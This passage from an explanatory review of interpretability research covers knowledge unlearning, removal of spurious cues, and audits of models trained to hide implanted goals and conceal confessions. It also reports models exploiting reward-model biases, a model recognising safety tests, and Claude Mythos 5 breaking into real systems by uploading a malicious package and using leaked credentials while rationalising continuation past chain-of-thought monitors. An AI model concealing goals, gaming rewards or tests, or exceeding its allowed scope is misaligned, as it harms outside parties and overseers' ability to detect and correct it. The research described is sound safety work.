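On Llama, RMU did almost as well as PISCES until the relearning test, when nearly all the removed knowledge came back. On Gemma, MEMIT matched PISCES after relearning, but only by ruining much of the model's other knowledge. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell to 57% of the original with MEMIT, compared with 97% with PISCES. PISCES was the only method that did well on every measure, yet over half of the original accuracy on the removed concepts still came back after relearning. The relearning text for each concept was only its Wikipedia article, with the answers to the test questions removed.

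The method also depends on the SAE having a clear feature for the concept. It worked best on concepts such as golf and baseball, and worse on uranium, for which the SAE had no clear feature. If someone has already trained the SAE, the method takes about a fifth of RMU's computation for one concept on Gemma, but training an SAE from scratch would add a lot of computation.

Some of the surviving knowledge may be outside the MLPs. Every word fragment enters a model as a fixed vector called an embedding, and the embedding of "Hogwarts" already carries information about Harry Potter. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) introduced EMBER, a method for removing this information. EMBER breaks the embeddings into directions that small groups of words share, finds the directions concentrated on the concept's words, and subtracts them from those words' embeddings. It changes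 the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary per concept.

Adding EMBER to RMU on Gemma lowered accuracy on four-option questions about the concept from 43.4% to 29.9%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on similar topics rose from 72.4% to 80.8%. When the models wrote their own answers, accuracy on the concept rose slightly, from 7.3% to 12.0%, but accuracy on similar topics rose more, from 46.0% to 63.8%. Resistance to relearning improved the most. On Llama, a version that also edits the MLPs held accuracy after relearning to 35%, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods.

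Suslik and Geva also worked on PISCES, so this is one group improving its own approach. They split up the embeddings with a form of matrix factorisation instead of SAEs, which they considered unsuitable for embeddings. The choice of directions mattered. EMBER alone lowered Llama's accuracy on the concept to 45.8%, while adding random noise to the same embeddings left it at 76.9%.

### Keeping the knowledge out of training

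The strongest alternative, removing dangerous documents before training, needs no interpretability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) does this for dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Its filter checks each document against a list of terms and passes those with two or more matches to a small classifier, which judges whether the content is really a concern. A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

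O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of related text, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Several hundred steps or fewer had usually been enough to undo earlier safeguards. They did not test PISCES or any SAE method, and they used different models and questions from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Still, filtering looks far more durable because the gap between one Wikipedia article and 300 million tokens is so large.

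Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. An additional fine-tuning defence helped with this, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that filtering also requires control of the training data and a great deal of computation. It comes too late for a model that already exists or a problem discovered after training. Those are the cases where erasing knowledge from the weights is worth attempting.

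### Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

A spurious correlation is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Suppose every professor in a set of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier trained to tell the professions apart can label every biography correctly by detecting only gender. The usual remedies need some examples that break the pattern, such as labelled biographies of female professors and male nurses.

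Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a method called SHIFT for cases where no such examples are available. They trained a classifier on exactly this kind of data, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They had SAEs for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the main activations at every layer, and needed to find the features that mattered to the classifier. Ablating each one in turn would have been slow, so they estimated the effect from the slope of the classifier's error:

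change in error ≈ (0 − f) × slope

If a feature has strength 3 and the error falls by 0.2 for each unit of strength, the slope is −0.2. Ablating the feature should then raise the error by about 0.6. Marks and colleagues made the estimate more accurate by averaging the slope at ten points between zero and the feature's actual strength. They found 67 features that mattered.

They then inspected each feature by hand, looking at the texts that activated it most and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted language associated with women, and ablated those 55. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier a little more on the same biased data.

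The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy measures how well the classifier's output predicts the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the profession accuracy for the group on which the classifier did worst.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
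| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck is the fairest baseline because, like SHIFT, it works without pattern-breaking examples. Its classifier's only input is how closely a text matches each concept on a list. SHIFT beat it on all three measures, and with further training came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. SHIFT needed the SAE because individual neurons were too hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues had planned to run SHIFT on neurons too, but found almost none they could interpret. Even when they used gender labels to choose which neurons to remove, the result was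 much worse than with SAE features.

SHIFT therefore needs no extra labels, but it does need SAEs covering the model and a person willing to read dozens of features. In principle, that person doesn't need to know what the misleading cue is. But the researchers had created the gender bias themselves, so their experiment was an easier test than finding an unknown cue. They also tested only one pair of professions on one tiny model. When balanced examples can be collected, training on them is probably the better choice. SHIFT is more promising when every available example contains the cue.

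### From a method to a benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adapted SHIFT into an automatic test called Spurious Correlation Removal and used it, alongside seven other measures, to compare more than 200 SAEs. The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

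The SHIFT result before further training would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. But SAEBench replaces the person with a probe trained on labels for the misleading cue, and ablates the features that contribute most to the probe. This makes it possible to test hundreds of SAEs, but it uses the labels that SHIFT was meant to do without. The benchmark measures how well an SAE separates gender from profession, but does not test whether a person could spot an unexpected cue.

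For most designs, larger SAEs did worse on this test. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a broad concept such as gender splits into many narrow features as an SAE grows, so ablating a fixed number of them removes less of the concept. The main exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together. SAEBench also includes an unlearning test based on the method of Farrell and colleagues, which counts only settings that preserve at least 99% accuracy on unrelated questions. SAEs from the deepest layers tested scored close to zero on it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

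David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, later audited six of its measures, though not the unlearning test, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin found that the Spurious Correlation Removal score sometimes fell as an SAE trained, as if training made the SAE worse. On artificial data where the true features were known, better SAEs scored lower when large numbers of features were ablated. Chanin advises researchers to stop using the score to evaluate SAEs. This leaves the Matryoshka result in doubt and researchers with little guidance on which SAE to choose for SHIFT.

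## Finding hidden behaviour and its causes

SHIFT worked because a person could look at a feature and see that it was irrelevant to the task. Developers also want to detect things such as harmful requests and unintended goals in a running model. How useful interpretability is for this depends heavily on whether they already know what they are looking for.

### When the target is known

One way to flag harmful requests is to train an ordinary probe on a model's activations, using labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether an SAE improves on this. They selected the SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on those. If the SAE has already isolated the right concept, the classifier has less to learn, so it should cope better with poor data. The team therefore included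 conditions in which an ordinary probe might do badly, such as few examples, wrong labels, unbalanced classes and test data unlike the training data.

SAE probes performed best on some of the 113 datasets, but any extra method will do so somewhere by luck. A more useful test compared picking the best method on validation data with and without SAE probes among the options, and adding them gave no consistent gain. SAEs also looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simpler methods then achieved similar results.

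Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Ordinary probes were almost perfect even on these. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data, and those that used about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Ordinary probes also did worse when given the SAE's approximation of each activation instead of the activation itself, so the SAE was probably discarding some relevant information.

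One result favoured the SAEs. They had exposed spurious correlations in the team's data, and the researchers cleaned these up before the comparison, which helped the ordinary probes. This fits the team's later preference for using SAEs for discovery.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable contest for steering in *AxBench*. They tried to make two Gemma models work a given concept into their answers while still following the user's instructions. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept (c), its response to the instruction (i) and its fluency (f). The score was the harmonic mean:

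score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a method can't score well by forcing in the concept at the expense of everything else. Prompting averaged 0.89, ahead of fine-tuning. SAEs averaged 0.17, below the 0.24 of difference in means, a simple method that subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. Difference in means was also among the best methods at detecting concepts, where SAEs were again not competitive.

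The concepts came from the labels of SAE features, which should have favoured the SAEs. But those labels describe the text that activates a feature, and strengthening a feature that detects a concept well may do little to make the model produce that concept. Prompting works only if the model follows instructions, which is a poor assumption when researchers suspect it has hidden behaviour.

### When the target is unknown

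An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, and three of four teams of their colleagues found the objective. Such exercises are hard to repeat because people who know the answer cannot take part again.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead of people, so that they could compare tools over many runs. They implanted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained some copies on chats that demonstrated the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it.

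Many of the resulting models revealed their implanted behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They collected prompts that produced these confessions and rewrote the answers to leave the confessions out. One version of the training used only the rewritten answers, while a harsher version, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions produced 56 models.

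The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the implanted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised that to 58.0%. In that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued each as raw text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools had the target write the user's next message, which reached 53.2%, or continue an answer that someone else had begun, which reached 51.6%.

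The five white-box tools were SAEs, two kinds of steering vector, the logit lens (which converts a middle layer's activation into the words the model would predict if that activation came from the last layer) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Their average effect depended on how the target model had been trained.

| Behaviour implanted with | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
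|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten answers only | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Chats | Rewritten answers only | Almost no change, at about 34% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Chats | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

Black-box tools also had trouble with the hardest models. On those that combined chats with KTO, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Models trained on documents contributed much of the 58.0%, because continuing raw text resembles their training and can reproduce the documents' contents. On the document-trained models given the milder training against confession, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs. If a hidden behaviour arose in some other way, there might be no such text to recover.

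Sheshadri and colleagues examined why extra information can make an investigating agent perform worse. One reason was that the agent sometimes didn't use what it had. When it could request raw-text continuations but had to write the openings itself, it never requested any in two thirds of runs. Much of the best-performing tool's advantage comes from automating the openings.

Other tools misled the agent. One steering vector was meant to make the target model more honest, but the steered model often claimed to have faults it did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

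The third problem was turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One target model had learned to cheat on impossible coding problems by writing code that passed only the visible tests. SAEs revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. On a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, features about AI governance led the agent to the right questions, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two black-box tools.

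These results depend on both the tool and the investigator using it. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator might learn more from a list of SAE features. The targets may also be unusually easy, since narrow training of this kind tends to leave traces in a small, readable part of a model's activations. The comparison is still demanding for white-box methods, because it scores the investigator's conclusion and gives no credit for a feature that looks relevant only to someone who already knows the answer.

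### Turning activations into text

Part of the problem may be that SAE output is hard to read, and one remedy is to have a model describe in words what an activation contains. Activation oracles do this by answering questions about the activation. Researchers train them on activations for which they know the right answer, then use them on activations for which they don't. However, an oracle can produce a plausible reply from the question alone, for example when asked whether a model thinks a user is Russian.

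Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation x and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. If x̂ is its attempt, the error is

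error = ‖x − x̂‖²

Training improves both parts together and doesn't require anyone to label what the activation means. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as input and x as the target. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the text makes sense, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers fixed this by first training both parts on summaries of the text that led up to each activation, and by penalising the verbaliser for changing too much during reinforcement learning. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is perfect.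 Training on the summaries alone brought this to between 0.3 and 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The team tested NLAs on the kind of model Anthropic used in its 2025 exercise. This version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of the reward models used to train chatbots, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why. An auditing agent succeeded only if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting documented flaws in its reward; finding the preference for chocolate was not enough.

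Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any of the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and read NLA explanations that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. SAEs had features for individual quirks but not for the idea that connected them, and they did not reliably raise the success rate. NLAs still helped when agents could search all the training data, but added nothing when agents could search only the portion containing the Oxford documents, where a simple search found the answer almost at once.

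This result is better for white-box methods than AuditBench's, but it comes from one model, and the tool's inventors ran the test. They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, after deciding that the earlier rules undervalued it. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never the reward models behind them, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

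The biggest risk with NLAs is that their explanations can include invented details. When the input was a text about Korean historical records, one explanation included the name of a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the input and found that broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more reliable. They therefore look for repeated themes in the explanations and confirm anything important by other means.

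Researchers can check claims about the input against the input itself. They have no comparable way to check a claim that the model "suspects a test", and the error rate for claims about the input may not apply to such claims. Deleting a true claim tended to reduce the reconstructor's accuracy more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

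### Does the model know it is a test?

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often identified safety tests as tests, so its good behaviour in them was hard to interpret. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations during the tests, measured misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. They also tried SAEs for the same purpose, but these worked no better than the simple vector.

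This is one of the most useful applications of a model's internals, since a prompt that insists "this is not a test" may only make the model suspicious. But the rise has more than one possible explanation. The subtraction may have disrupted the model, as seemed to happen in some of the unlearning experiments. Subtracting random vectors of the same size is a check on that, but it doesn't rule out that the vector carries something besides test awareness. For example, a prompt that announces a safety test may also evoke caution, in which case subtracting the difference would remove some of that caution too.

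Work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, suggests how to narrow this down. They steered the model on six evaluations, and the share of transcripts in which NLA explanations mentioned a test rose when they steered towards test awareness and fell when they steered away from it. This is evidence that the vector has its intended effect, but it doesn't rule out side effects. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. Signs of awareness fell or stayed level in all of them, although some of the differences were within the noise. Rewriting prompts involves no vector, so side effects of steering could not explain an increase in misconduct on the rewritten tests, but the team measured only awareness on them, not misconduct.

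NLAs picked up this awareness even when the model didn't mention it. The researchers' grader flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, which they treated as background noise. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test. These percentages are useful for comparing evaluations but do not measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. The researchers did not show that an NLA was necessary, and they acknowledge that a probe, or asking the model afterwards, might also work.

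### Tracing real failures to their causes

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka, but the NLA explanations referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The model seemed to persistently represent the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

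Here the interpretation led to a specific fault that anyone with the data could confirm, so nobody had to take the interpretation on trust. Someone might have guessed the fault from the Russian answers alone, but the early references to the language made bad data a more likely explanation than a stray cue in the prompt.

The cyberattacks that Lindsey gives as a reason for Anthropic's change of priorities were much harder to explain. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked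 by one of them to enter a security company's database.

Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet around it was a simulation. In its first report, in July, Anthropic largely took this at face value. The later investigation concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. Most of the evidence for this came from black-box experiments. When investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output on its own, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident.

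The investigators also edited the transcript and reran the model from the edited point. Adding stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to the upload raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. A reminder of the exercise's scope stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier, which suggests that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to continue.

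Anthropic then tested whether Mythos 5 internally represented the systems as real. It used NLAs and a second tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. In passages that called the environment simulated, the lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in matched text. Of 234 actions where the model described the environment as simulated, NLA explanations for 44 indicated that it was real.

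Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive and inconclusive on its own, which seems right. NLAs invent details, and the 44 cases would be more informative if compared with how often NLAs produce the same signal when a model really is in a simulation. Some of the explanations described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so they may only have paraphrased the text. For another model, the investigators checked answers in which it agreed to stop and found no reliable sign of rationalisation. That check can't show whether NLAs detect rationalisation or just paraphrase the text either, because those answers contain no argument for continuing.

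The investigation also found no single cause in training, such as the batch of bad data behind the Russian answers. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment training reduced it on a separate test, which may explain why newer models do better.

The incident is still a practical reason for better white-box monitoring. When Anthropic ran its newer chain-of-thought monitors on the transcripts, they missed Mythos 5 because its written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that read activations would not have to rely on that reasoning. But to catch this incident with NLAs, it would have had to act on a signal present in only one fifth of the relevant actions, without flagging every model that really was working in a simulation.
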